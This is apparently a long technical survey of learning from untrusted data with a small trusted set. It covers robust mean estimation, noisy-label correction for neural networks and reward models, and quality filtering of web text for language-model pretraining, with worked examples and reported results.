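If the data lie in a ball of radius r, the coordinate variances sum to at most r², so the average of k trusted examples has error at most about r/√k in any dimension. For the Gaussian data, the error is √(d/k), where d is the dimension. Untrusted data can help reduce this error when d is large.

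The rule for bounded data assumes the worst case, though. The clean pictures in the camera example also lie inside a ball, with a radius of about 1,000σ. If the learner knew nothing else, it could guarantee only an error of about 270σ from 14 verified pictures, and it should discard the untrusted ones. In fact, the average of those 14 pictures has an error of about 27σ, and the untrusted pictures are useful because the learner knows that the noise is small in every direction.

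For Gaussian data, thresholding achieves a squared error of order f(λ, d), provided this is below some constant. The first term is now d/N(t), so with k trusted points, the break-even corruption rate for a large source is about √(d/k). The same number of trusted points gives a less accurate estimate in higher dimensions, so more heavily corrupted sources become worth using. With 10,000 trusted points, the break-even rate is 1% in one dimension, 10% in 100 dimensions and 50% in 2,500, ignoring constants.

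The estimator here is a weighted *Tukey median*, which is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest total weight of data on one side of any plane through it. Zhao and Wan note that this estimator is impractical in high dimensions because nobody can compute it in polynomial time.

In one dimension, the threshold rule for Gaussians is optimal up to constants. In d dimensions, the upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, and the same gap appears for linear regression. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the upper bound can't be tight for semi-verified learning, because it grows without limit as d increases, while the error of Charikar and colleagues' methods doesn't depend on d.

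Their attack on one-dimensional Gaussians helps explain what happens in between. Suppose the true mean is either δ or −δ. The adversary adds points so that the density of the whole dataset at every x is proportional to the larger of the two possible Gaussian densities. The dataset then has the same distribution whichever mean is true. For small δ, the attack works if the clean fraction is at most about 1 − 0.8δ.

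An adversary can apply the same attack to m coordinates at once, choosing the sign separately in each. The limits on the clean fraction multiply, so the attack works if α is at most about (1 − 0.8δ)^m. This means the total shift across the coordinates, mδ, can be at most about 1.25·log(1/α). Because that total is fixed, dividing it among more coordinates reduces the length of the hidden shift, δ√m.

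At α = 0.25, the adversary can hide a shift of 0.0146 in each of 120 coordinates, for a total length of 0.16. With 10,000 coordinates, it can hide only 0.00017 in each, for a total of 0.017. But the sampling error of a trusted average increases with every added coordinate. In high dimensions, untrusted data can remove most of that error because the adversary can't hide a large shift in every direction at once.

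The attack also gives a lower bound on the number of trusted points a learner needs. In the example with 120 coordinates, the untrusted data contain no information about the 120 signs, even with infinitely many untrusted points. With 4,700 trusted points, the average of each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.0146, the same size as the shift, so the learner will often get the signs wrong. Even the best possible estimate has a typical error of about 0.11. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore takes more than 4,700 trusted points. Corollary 1.5 gives 19,000 when its constants are set to 1.

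If the adversary chooses the number of coordinates to suit k, this argument gives a minimum proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴, provided the data have at least about log²(1/α)/ε² dimensions. Corollary 1.5 has the same form, so the fourth power of ε seems to be unavoidable and not just a weakness of the tournament. With unlimited untrusted data and known covariance, the smallest possible error would then be, up to constants, the lower of

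√(d/k) and √log(1/α)/k^(1/4).

The trusted-only baseline and the high-accuracy list have equal error when d is about log(1/α)·√k. With a million trusted points and α = 0.25, that is about 1,400 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, the untrusted data improve the error by at most a constant factor.

### The methods compared

The table's running time for short lists under bounded covariance comes from *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020), which presents one of several fast methods. The method takes little longer than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

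The table below sets σ = 1 and omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The entries for high accuracy use L = exp(log²(1/α)/ε²).

| Method | Trusted points | Untrusted points | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the trusted points | k | none | √(d/k) | one pass over the trusted data |
| Short list, then selection (bounded covariance) | log(1/α) | d/α | 1/√α | close to PCA |
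| Short list, then selection (Gaussian, identity covariance) | log(1/α) | d^(log(1/α)) | √log(1/α) | d^(log(1/α)) |
| Direct estimator (bounded covariance) | 1 | well above d/α | 1/√α | up to n rounds of PCA |
| High-accuracy list, then selection (Gaussian, identity covariance) | (log L)/ε² | d^(log L) + exp(L) | ε | d^(log L), plus more than exp(L) |

In the camera example, with d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the list and direct methods need only a handful of trusted pictures, but their error stays at several σ. The next usable option is to average trusted pictures, which takes 10,000 of them to reach an error of σ. By its formula, the high-accuracy method would need only about five trusted pictures for the same error, but it would also need about 10⁸⁷ untrusted ones, which is too many to be practical.

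Chaudhuri and colleagues posed the optimal error rates for semi-verified learning as an open problem, and Chen and colleagues cite it as one of the reasons for their work. The calculation with 120 coordinates suggests an answer for Gaussians with known covariance, but only if untrusted data are unlimited. It doesn't show how the error depends on the number of untrusted points at realistic sizes, or what an efficient algorithm can achieve. A mixture of sources with many different corruption rates is harder still, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think it requires a new measure of a dataset's quality to replace f(λ, d).

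Researchers are still studying optimal rates even for the case where most points are clean and the learner has no trusted data. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies Gaussian data in which an adversary may replace any share of the points below one half, and the learner knows in advance a set that contains the mean. A trusted set would matter most when the corrupted share is just past one half, where an estimator without one can no longer give a single reliable answer.

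## Training neural networks on bad labels with a small clean set

Suppose a company has 100,000 photos of cats and dogs, with the labels swapped on a random 70% of them. A network trained on these labels learns to label cats as dogs, because about 70% of the cat photos are labeled that way. The untrusted data fit equally well whether the network is right and 30% of the labels are wrong, or its exact opposite is right and 70% are wrong. The learner therefore has a list of two candidates, and a few trusted labels can show which one is right.

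Suppose the better of the two classifiers is 90% accurate, so its opposite is 10% accurate. The learner keeps the one that agrees with more of the trusted labels. With one trusted label, it chooses correctly 90% of the time. With three, the probability of choosing correctly is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97%, so three are enough for 95% confidence. If the better classifier is 80% accurate, the learner needs seven trusted labels, and if it is 60% accurate, about 65.

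The worst corruption rate here is 50%, at which the labels contain no information about which photos show cats. A higher rate can do less harm. For example, a learner who knew that every label had been swapped could swap them all back and have perfect labels.

### Correcting for how each class is mislabelled

With more than two classes, the learner has to find out which classes the labels confuse and how often. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate this from a small trusted set. Their method, Gold Loss Correction (GLC), has three steps:

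1. Train a network on the untrusted labels. For any photo, it outputs the probability of each label that the untrusted source might give.
2. For each true class, average these outputs over the trusted photos of that class. The averages form the rows of a matrix Ĉ, whose entry in row i and column j estimates how often an item of class i has the label j.
3. Train a second network. On trusted photos, use the ordinary loss. On untrusted photos, multiply the network's output s by the matrix to get Ĉᵀs, the probabilities of the noisy labels, and compare these with the label the photo has.

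Take three classes, and suppose the trusted set has two photos of cats. The first network gives one of them probabilities of 0.2 for "cat", 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "rabbit", and gives the other 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose the other two classes give these rows:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
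| Dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rabbit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the second network gives an untrusted photo labelled "dog" a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, the corrected probability of the label "dog" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57, and the loss is −ln 0.57, or 0.56. If it gave dog a probability of 1, the corrected probability would be only 0.3 and the loss 1.20, so the label "dog" is now evidence for a cat. Over many cat photos, the average loss is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 1, because only that output, once corrected, matches the proportions of the photos' labels (30%, 60% and 10%).

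The second step assumes that, given the photo, the noisy label doesn't depend on the true class. This holds if the untrusted labellers saw only the photo, or if every photo has only one possible true class. It fails if a blurred cat and a blurred dog look identical but have different label errors, since the network must give both the same output. The noise that Hendrycks and colleagues simulated breaks the assumption in this way, but the method still worked, perhaps because few of their images were ambiguous.

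The method needs few trusted photos because it uses them mainly to estimate a small matrix. Counting the first network's top guesses on the trusted photos would give a biased matrix. In the example, the top guess for both cats is "dog", so counting would estimate that 100% of cats are labeled "dog" instead of 60%.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and similar image and text datasets. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted photos, averaged over corruption strengths from 0% to 100%. *Uniform* corruption replaces a label with a random class, and *flip* corruption changes it to one particular wrong class.

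| Training method | Uniform | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted photos only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| All labels, no correction | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Matrix estimated without trusted photos | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Matrix from top guesses on trusted photos | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The trusted photos made almost no difference for uniform corruption. At every strength below 100%, the right label is still the most common one for each class, so a learner can find it without them. When flip corruption exceeds 50%, the wrong label is the most common, and a method without trusted data cannot detect this.

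A set of 500 trusted photos also helped little when the untrusted labels came from a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time. GLC had an error of 26.9%, against 28.3% for training with no correction. With 5,000 trusted photos, GLC's error was 19.2%, against 25.9% with no correction. *Distillation*, which trains a network on the trusted photos alone and mixes its predictions into the untrusted labels, did slightly better, at 17.8%.

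### Reweighting examples by their gradients

A matrix describes how often a class is mislabelled, but not which photos have the wrong labels. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) instead give every untrusted example its own weight and update it at each training step. An example gains weight if training on it would reduce the loss on the trusted set.

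Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on untrusted example i, and let g be the gradient of the average loss on the trusted examples. If the learner takes a small step of size a with weights w_i, the parameters move by −aΣw_i g_i. The trusted loss then falls by about

a Σ w_i (g_i · g).

So the benefit of example i is proportional to the dot product g_i · g. The learner sets negative products to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. Suppose there are two parameters and g = (2, 1). Three untrusted examples with gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0) have dot products of 3, 1 and −4, so their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The last might be a cat photo labelled "dog", which pushes the network away from what it learns from the trusted cat photos.

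FLTrust later scored machines similarly, by comparing each machine's update with the server's own. Reweighting takes about three times as long as ordinary training because each batch needs extra gradient calculations.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed to random other classes and 1,000 trusted photos. The method was 86.9% accurate, against 68.0% for ordinary training and 46.6% for training on the trusted photos alone. However, weighting the training photos at random, without using any trusted photos, gave 86.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make the network less likely to memorise bad labels. The trusted photos helped more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the method was 61.3% accurate and random weights gave 58.0%.

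Random weights did much worse when 40% of the labels were changed to a single class, as happens when labellers overlook objects and mark them as background. With ten trusted photos per class (100 in total), reweighting reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for random weights. Stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the same 100 photos was simpler and nearly as accurate, at 85.2%. Reducing the trusted set from 100 photos to 15 lowered the accuracy of reweighting by about two percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain.

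Hendrycks and colleagues also tested this method. With 2,500 trusted photos on CIFAR-10, its average error was 30.5% for uniform corruption and 21.9% for flips, far above GLC's. Reweighting can only keep or discard a label, so it has no good labels to keep when all of them are wrong. GLC's matrix also extracts information from wrong labels, which is probably part of the reason its error is lower.

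### Weighting whole sources

Untrusted data often come in batches from different websites, laboratories or groups of workers. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) give each source a single weight based on how much its data differ from a trusted sample.

They measure the difference by the *discrepancy*. For a class H of classifiers, let ε_i(h) be the average loss of classifier h on data from source i, and ε_T(h) its average loss on the distribution of interest. The discrepancy is

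d_i = sup over h in H of |ε_i(h) − ε_T(h)|.

The discrepancy between two distributions is large if some classifier does well on one and badly on the other. For two-class problems, the learner can estimate it by reversing the labels in one of the two samples and training a classifier on both together. The classifier that does best on this combined set is the one whose accuracy differs most between the two samples with their original labels.

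Suppose source i has m_i examples and weight w_i, where the weights add up to one, and let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest weighted loss. If losses are at most M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*) + 4Σw_i R_i + 2Σw_i d_i + 6M√(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σw_i²/m_i).

Here h* is the best classifier in H, and R_i measures how easily H can fit random noise in a sample of size m_i. The third term accounts for the error from using sources that differ from the distribution of interest, and the last for the error from using too few examples.

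The bound itself is loose. With M = 1, δ = 5% and all the weight on a trusted set of 100 examples, the last term alone is 0.89. It also holds for weights fixed in advance, while a learner must choose them from the data. Konstantinov and Lampert use it as a guide and choose the weights that minimise

Σw_i d_i + λ√(Σw_i²/m_i),

with the discrepancies estimated from the samples and λ chosen by cross-validation on the trusted set.

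Suppose a learner has 100 trusted examples, 900 from a source with discrepancy 0.05 and 900 from a source with discrepancy 0.4. With λ = 1, the best weights are about 26% on the trusted examples, 74% on the first source and zero on the second. The weight per example falls linearly as the discrepancy rises, reaching zero at about 0.07. The weighted rule of Chaudhuri and colleagues has the same shape, but here the learner measures each source's quality instead of knowing its corruption rate.

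One experiment used Amazon reviews of 957 products. The task was to tell whether a review of one product was positive, given 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews with equal weight. The reviews of other products had not been corrupted and were only less relevant to the task.

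The second experiment used photos of animals and 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. The learner had 500 trusted photos and 59 untrusted sources of 500 photos each. Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted varying numbers of these sources, up to all 59, in one of six ways, such as shuffling labels, blurring photos or swapping colours. With 50 bad sources, their method clearly beat the trusted-only baseline in 442 of 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and was about equal in the other 68. With 59 bad sources, it matched the baseline in every case, while pooling all the data did clearly worse in 484 of the 510.

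### Newer results on images

Later methods do better than those of 2018 and 2019 on noise that varies from one photo to the next. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) trains a small network to repair labels. The main network has a second output that predicts the untrusted labels. For each trusted photo, this output gives the label the photo would probably have had in the untrusted data. The repair network learns to recover the true labels from these simulated labels and the main network's internal features. It then repairs the untrusted labels, the main network trains on the result, and the cycle repeats. To limit the damage from bad repairs, the method mixes new labels with earlier versions, in proportions chosen using trusted photos that were held back.

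With 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 photos and 60% label noise that depended on the individual photo, accuracy at the end of training was 85.2%. FasTEN, which also estimates a matrix from clean data, reached 61.9%. Meta-Weight-Net, which learns a weighting function from clean data, reached 52.4%, and ordinary training reached 39.7%. These gaps partly reflect memorisation late in training. The four methods' peak accuracies, in the same order, were 85.8%, 77.1%, 63.8% and 68.5%.

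In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a network trained only on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 photos was 68.7% accurate. They used a different network, so the comparison with the numbers above is rough, but it suggests that two of the methods that used clean data did worse than training on the clean photos alone.

Progress is harder to see on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos with labels from online shops. Lin and colleagues report 80.2% accuracy using all its photos with clean labels, and 78.2% using a tenth of them. GLC had reached 80.7% in 2018, although it used a different network and also trained directly on the cleanly labeled photos.

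Some new methods need no clean set. *LiNC* (2026) learns a trust value for each training example. With 50% symmetric noise, it raised final accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across ten datasets. This fits the results for uniform corruption, where the right label was usually still the most common one.

### Preference data and language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from people's feedback to score responses. People agree about some responses more than others, so the rate of wrong feedback varies. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate two rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that x gets a bad rating if it is good, and ν(x), the chance that x gets a good rating if it is bad. They note that noisy feedback alone generally cannot determine these rates.

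Their method first trains a network to predict the rates. It uses the predictions to undo the noise on average, then adjusts them until the recovered ratings resemble the clean ones for similar responses. Next, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad rating, the loss for a response that people rated good becomes

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν),

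and the loss for one that they rated bad is the same with the roles reversed. Take μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1. A truly good response gets a good rating 80% of the time, with loss (0.9ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀)/0.7, and a bad one 20% of the time, with loss (0.8ℓ₀ − 0.1ℓ₁)/0.7. The average is exactly ℓ₁, the loss it would have had with no noise.

The theorem requires the true rates, and μ + ν must be below 1 for every response. The cats and dogs example with 70% of labels swapped would violate this condition, because its rates add up to 1.4.

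Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the ratings clean and added simulated noise to the rest. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, one of three datasets, their method scored 0.34. The next best method with clean data scored 0.29, GLC scored 0.08 and training without correction scored −0.19. SelectiveRM, which uses no clean ratings, also scored 0.29, so how a method handles noise mattered at least as much as whether it had clean data. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the clean ratings.

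They also fine-tuned two language models using reward models trained on another dataset. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.79 with their method, 0.75 with the best rival method and 0.67 without correction.

Other researchers have applied reweighting to fine-tuning. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) weights examples in a large noisy dataset by whether they improve performance on a smaller trusted set. When a question has a poor answer, it keeps the question and has the model write a new answer. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) weights machine-generated conversations by their effect on the loss on real conversations. Adding the generated conversations without weights could make the model worse, but weighting them gave the best results in 11 of 14 settings.

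Learning a weight for each example takes a lot of computation with large models. *DataFlex* (2026) points out that the method of Ren and colleagues was meant for classification at moderate scale. Learning one weight per group of examples takes less computation, and *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) does this for a small language model.

A trusted set can also train a filter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a reward model on human-verified preferences and uses it to help select from tens of millions of unverified pairs.

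A low loss on the trusted set is useful only if that set resembles the intended use. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), learned data weights lowered validation loss for some models but did not consistently improve their results on other tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, a simpler weighting did better on average.

The best mix of labels also depends on their price and the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, and a mixture worked best with $256 to $512. From $1,024 upwards, buying only good labels, the trusted-only baseline, worked best.

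### Structured and arbitrary corruption

These methods work best on structured corruption, where label errors follow a pattern that a small clean set can reveal. Under arbitrary corruption, an adversary chooses each error separately and can avoid any pattern the learner looks for.

Suppose 5% of cats are black, and an adversary labels every black cat "dog" and changes no other labels. GLC correctly estimates that 5% of cats have the label "dog", but applies this rate to all cats. For a black cat labelled "dog", the corrected loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, if the network predicts "cat" and zero if it predicts "dog", so it trains the network to classify black cats as dogs. Trusted photos of black cats would counteract this, but a trusted set with 20 cats has a 36% chance of containing no black ones. Even with a separate error rate for each item, the theorem in *CleanRM* would not apply, because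 μ = 1 for black cats.

Ren and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the loss on the trusted set never rises, however the untrusted examples are corrupted. The guarantee covers only the trusted examples, so a large network can classify 1,000 trusted photos correctly and still be wrong about most others.

Konstantinov and Lampert's bound holds for any number of bad sources with any distributions, as long as each source's examples are drawn independently from its distribution. It is the closest of these results to a guarantee against an adversary. But the method gives each source a single weight, so it can't separate good examples from bad ones when every source contains both.

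Charikar and colleagues allow arbitrary bad points within a single dataset, but their theorem requires convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Zeng and Shen's learner handles arbitrary label errors, but it needs repeated labels for the same item and an expert to answer chosen questions.

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes reweighting as a way to reduce the influence of noisy or poisoned samples. The experiments above support this for noise in the form of random errors, simulated mistakes, and damaged or irrelevant sources. None of them tested an attacker who knew the method and chose the bad examples to defeat it.

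## Filtering web text against a curated reference corpus

In *pretraining*, the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text. This text has no labels to correct, so a developer who distrusts some of it has to decide which pages to keep. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of the web every month. Each snapshot has about three billion pages, including spam, menus and lists of keywords.

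Developers can't check every page of a web crawl by hand, but they have collections that people have already curated, such as Wikipedia. They use one of these as a *reference corpus* and train a filter to keep the web pages that resemble it. The reference corpus serves as the trusted data and the web crawl as the untrusted data.

### What the classifier's score measures

Suppose a developer mixes 100,000 reference pages with 100,000 raw web pages and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Explanations of scientific ideas make up 3% of the reference pages and 1% of the web pages, so the mixture contains 3,000 from the reference and 1,000 from the web. If the classifier can't distinguish these 4,000 pages from one another, its best estimate is that each has a 75% probability of coming from the reference. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, which matches the fact that such pages are three times as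 common in the reference as on the web.

In general, let p(x) be the probability of page x under the reference and q(x) its probability under the web. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

f(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so f(x)/(1 − f(x)) = p(x)/q(x).

With unequal numbers, all the odds change by the same factor, so the ranking of pages stays the same. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a page gets a high score if it is both common in the reference and rare on the web.

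If a fraction α of web pages are good and have the same distribution as the reference, then page x is good with probability αp(x)/q(x), which is α times the odds. At α = 0.1, a page with odds of 5 is good with probability one half, and no page can have odds above 10, because its probability of being good would exceed one. So if a well-calibrated classifier scores some pages at 0.99, or odds of 99, at most about 1% of the web can be distributed like the reference.

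In practice, classifiers use only certain features of a page, such as its word counts, so p and q are the distributions of those features. Two pages with the same features get the same score, even if their content differs.

### A language model of Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built an early filter, *CCNet*, that used language models instead of a classifier. They trained a simple model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages to predict each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the four before it. They then measured the model's *perplexity* on every web page. If the model gives each token of a page a probability of 1/200, for example, the perplexity is 200. A low perplexity means the page reads like Wikipedia.

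The reference was fairly small, with 534 megabytes of text for English and 12 for Gujarati. For each language, Wenzek and colleagues divided the pages into three equal parts by perplexity, called head, middle and tail. They trained word vectors on each part and tested them on analogies. In English, the vectors scored 77.9% when trained on the head, 74.2% on the middle and 62.0% on the tail. The gap was smaller in Polish, with 65.3% for the head and 59.9% for the tail.

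They also compared the head with the trusted-only baseline, Wikipedia alone. They pretrained BERT, a model for classifying text, on each and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. Across four languages, average accuracy was 75.9% with the head and 72.6% with Wikipedia. The difference was largest in Urdu (64.3% against 57.3%), where Wikipedia has so little text that pretraining on it was barely better than not pretraining. In English, where the two datasets were of similar size, the head still scored 2.2 points higher. The experiment didn't include unfiltered web text, so it doesn't show how much of this gain came from the filter.

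Perplexity depends only on p(x). A page of stock phrases can have low perplexity even if such pages are more common on the web than in Wikipedia, whereas a classifier would give it a low score. Perplexity also penalises unusual vocabulary. Wenzek and colleagues found blog comments and specialist forums in the high-perplexity tail, and they deleted nothing because some of it might be useful.

### GPT-3's random retention

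OpenAI filtered far more strictly for its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier trained to separate raw Common Crawl pages from curated text. The curated text included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. This reference corpus was large. Wikipedia contributed 3 billion tokens to GPT-3's training data, and an expanded WebText 19 billion.

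The filter kept a page with score s if a random number from a Pareto distribution was above 1 − s. With the software they used, this gives a page a probability of

(2 − s)^(−a)

of staying, where a is a setting that they fixed at 9. A page with a score of 1 always stays. At a score of 0.9 the probability is 42%, at 0.5 it is 2.6%, and at zero it is 0.2%. The few low-scoring pages that survive add some variety. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3%.

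The same setting can have quite different effects with another classifier. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, replicated this filter with WebText-like pages as the reference. With that classifier, a = 9 would have kept 6.0% of pages. *The Pile* used a = 3, which kept 23.9%.

Brown and colleagues reported that their filter improved the model's loss on a range of other text, but they didn't publish a detailed comparison. Gao (2021) ran one in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. He applied the rule with six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, and took 40 gigabytes of the surviving text from each. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. Because the sets were the same size, any difference between the models came from the choice of pages, not from a shortage of text.

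Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. On almost every task, the strictest filter was not the best. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for it too strongly. A high score partly reflects good writing and partly a superficial resemblance to WebText, and a very strict filter selects mainly for the resemblance.

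Gao tested this by measuring the share of kept pages that resembled books. If the filter favoured good writing in general, that share should have risen as the filter got stricter. Instead, it stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, and then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined earlier. These results come from one classifier and fairly small models, and he does not expect the exact thresholds to apply elsewhere.

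### Resampling to match the reference

GPT-3's rule does not guarantee anything about the overall distribution of the text it keeps. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) aimed to select text with the same distribution as the reference corpus. Page x has probability p(x) under the reference distribution and q(x) under the web distribution. If a learner draws web pages with probability proportional to p(x)/q(x), page x appears in the selection in proportion to q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x), as it does in the reference.

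Estimating p and q for whole pages is hopeless, since almost every page is unique. Their method, DSIR, uses simplified features:

1. List every word and every pair of adjacent words in a page, assign each to one of 10,000 buckets with a hash function, and count the entries in each bucket.
2. Estimate each bucket's probability in the reference and on the web from how often it occurs in each.
3. For every entry in a page, divide the first probability by the second. Multiply these ratios together to get the page's weight.
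4. Draw pages without replacement, with probability proportional to their weights.

The computation is cheap. One machine with 96 processor cores selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours.

In the main test, the method used Wikipedia and books as the reference and chose 51.2 million of the Pile's 1.6 billion passages, about 3%. Xie and colleagues trained a BERT model on each selection and tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

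| Selection method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Random | 80.3 |
| GPT-3's rule | 79.9 |
| Highest classifier scores | 81.5 |
| Highest DSIR weights | 81.4 |
| DSIR with resampling | 82.3 |

GPT-3's rule did no better than chance, perhaps because the web text in the Pile had already been through a similar filter. Random draws did better than taking the pages with the highest weights, which suggests that variety matters.

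In a second experiment, the reference texts came from the task the model would later perform, such as classifying biomedical papers. Averaged over eight tasks, DSIR scored 83.8, random selection 82.6 and expert curation 83.5. Using the classifier's odds as weights gave only 83.2. The identity is exact only for a perfect classifier, and Xie and colleagues found that simple counting needed less tuning. The choice of reference mattered more than the method, since scores fell by 6% on average when they gave each task the worst of the eight selections.

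*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that DSIR is biased against long pages when it is applied to whole documents. The logarithm of a page's weight is a sum with one term for each word and word pair, and for ordinary web text these terms are negative on average, so longer pages tend to get lower weights. If the average term is −0.01, a typical page of 100 words has about 66 million times the weight of a typical page of 1,000 words. Dividing the sum by the number of terms reduces the bias. Xie and colleagues would not have seen it in their own tests because their passages were all the same length.

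### Instruction data and model-made grades

Filters for general training text were still controversial in early 2024. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used only hand-written rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) called it an open question whether quality filters help.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) soon gave much clearer evidence from 416 controlled experiments, which fixed the model and training procedure and varied only the data. The data came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens assembled from Common Crawl. The best filter was fastText, a simple classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs. Its reference combined OpenHermes, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, with highly rated posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain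 language. It included no encyclopedia articles. The full collections have only about 240,000 and 325,000 documents.

The filter kept the top 10% of the pages that reached it. Rules and deduplication had already removed most of the pool, and the final dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the pool. Depending on the details of the filter, models with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality did little to help identify useful pages.

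These experiments can be run on small models, which takes less compute, because datasets rank in nearly the same order on small and large models. The correlation between results for models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters was 0.96.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered without a reference corpus, so the density-ratio identity doesn't apply. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. As Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, a large language model first grades a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learns to predict those grades, since running the large one on the whole web would cost too much. The resulting score estimates the grade the large model would give a page. In a comparison cited by *Nemotron-CC*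 (2024), the *DataComp-LM* classifier selected better training text than FineWeb-Edu's.

### Why filtered text doesn't match the reference

A filter with a cutoff does something other than get more text like the reference, although developers often describe these filters that way. As a small example, suppose there are only three kinds of page, in the proportions given in the first columns.

| Kind of page | Reference | Web | Ratio | Top 2% of the web | Top 12% of the web | Resampled |
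|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 40% | 2% | 20 | 100% | 17% | 40% |
| News | 40% | 10% | 4 | none | 83% | 40% |
| Chat | 20% | 88% | 0.23 | none | none | 20% |

The strict cutoff keeps only textbook pages, although these make up less than half of the reference. The looser one keeps news and textbook pages in the same proportions as on the web. Only resampling reproduces the proportions in the reference.

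Nait Saada and colleagues observed this effect when they trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that they had filtered against various references. For most of the references, stricter filters gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But as the filters got stricter, the models' loss on the reference usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the references, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

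Nait Saada and colleagues then divided one reference corpus into ten parts by the classifier's scores. As the filter got stricter, the models kept improving on the top-scoring part and got much worse on the lowest-scoring part. The lowest-scoring reference pages are those that most resemble the web, and they argue that many of these pages are poor. The cutoff thus filters the reference as well as the web, and most of its benefit comes from removing bad text.

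They also compared the cutoff with a form of importance resampling. Resampling gave a lower loss on the reference, but the cutoff gave better accuracy on science questions unless those questions were themselves the reference. Xie and colleagues, however, had found that resampling beat a cutoff on GLUE. The two studies used different kinds of model, text pools and tests, so their results may not conflict. The newer study started from ordinary web text rather than the partly curated Pile, so it is probably the better guide to current practice.

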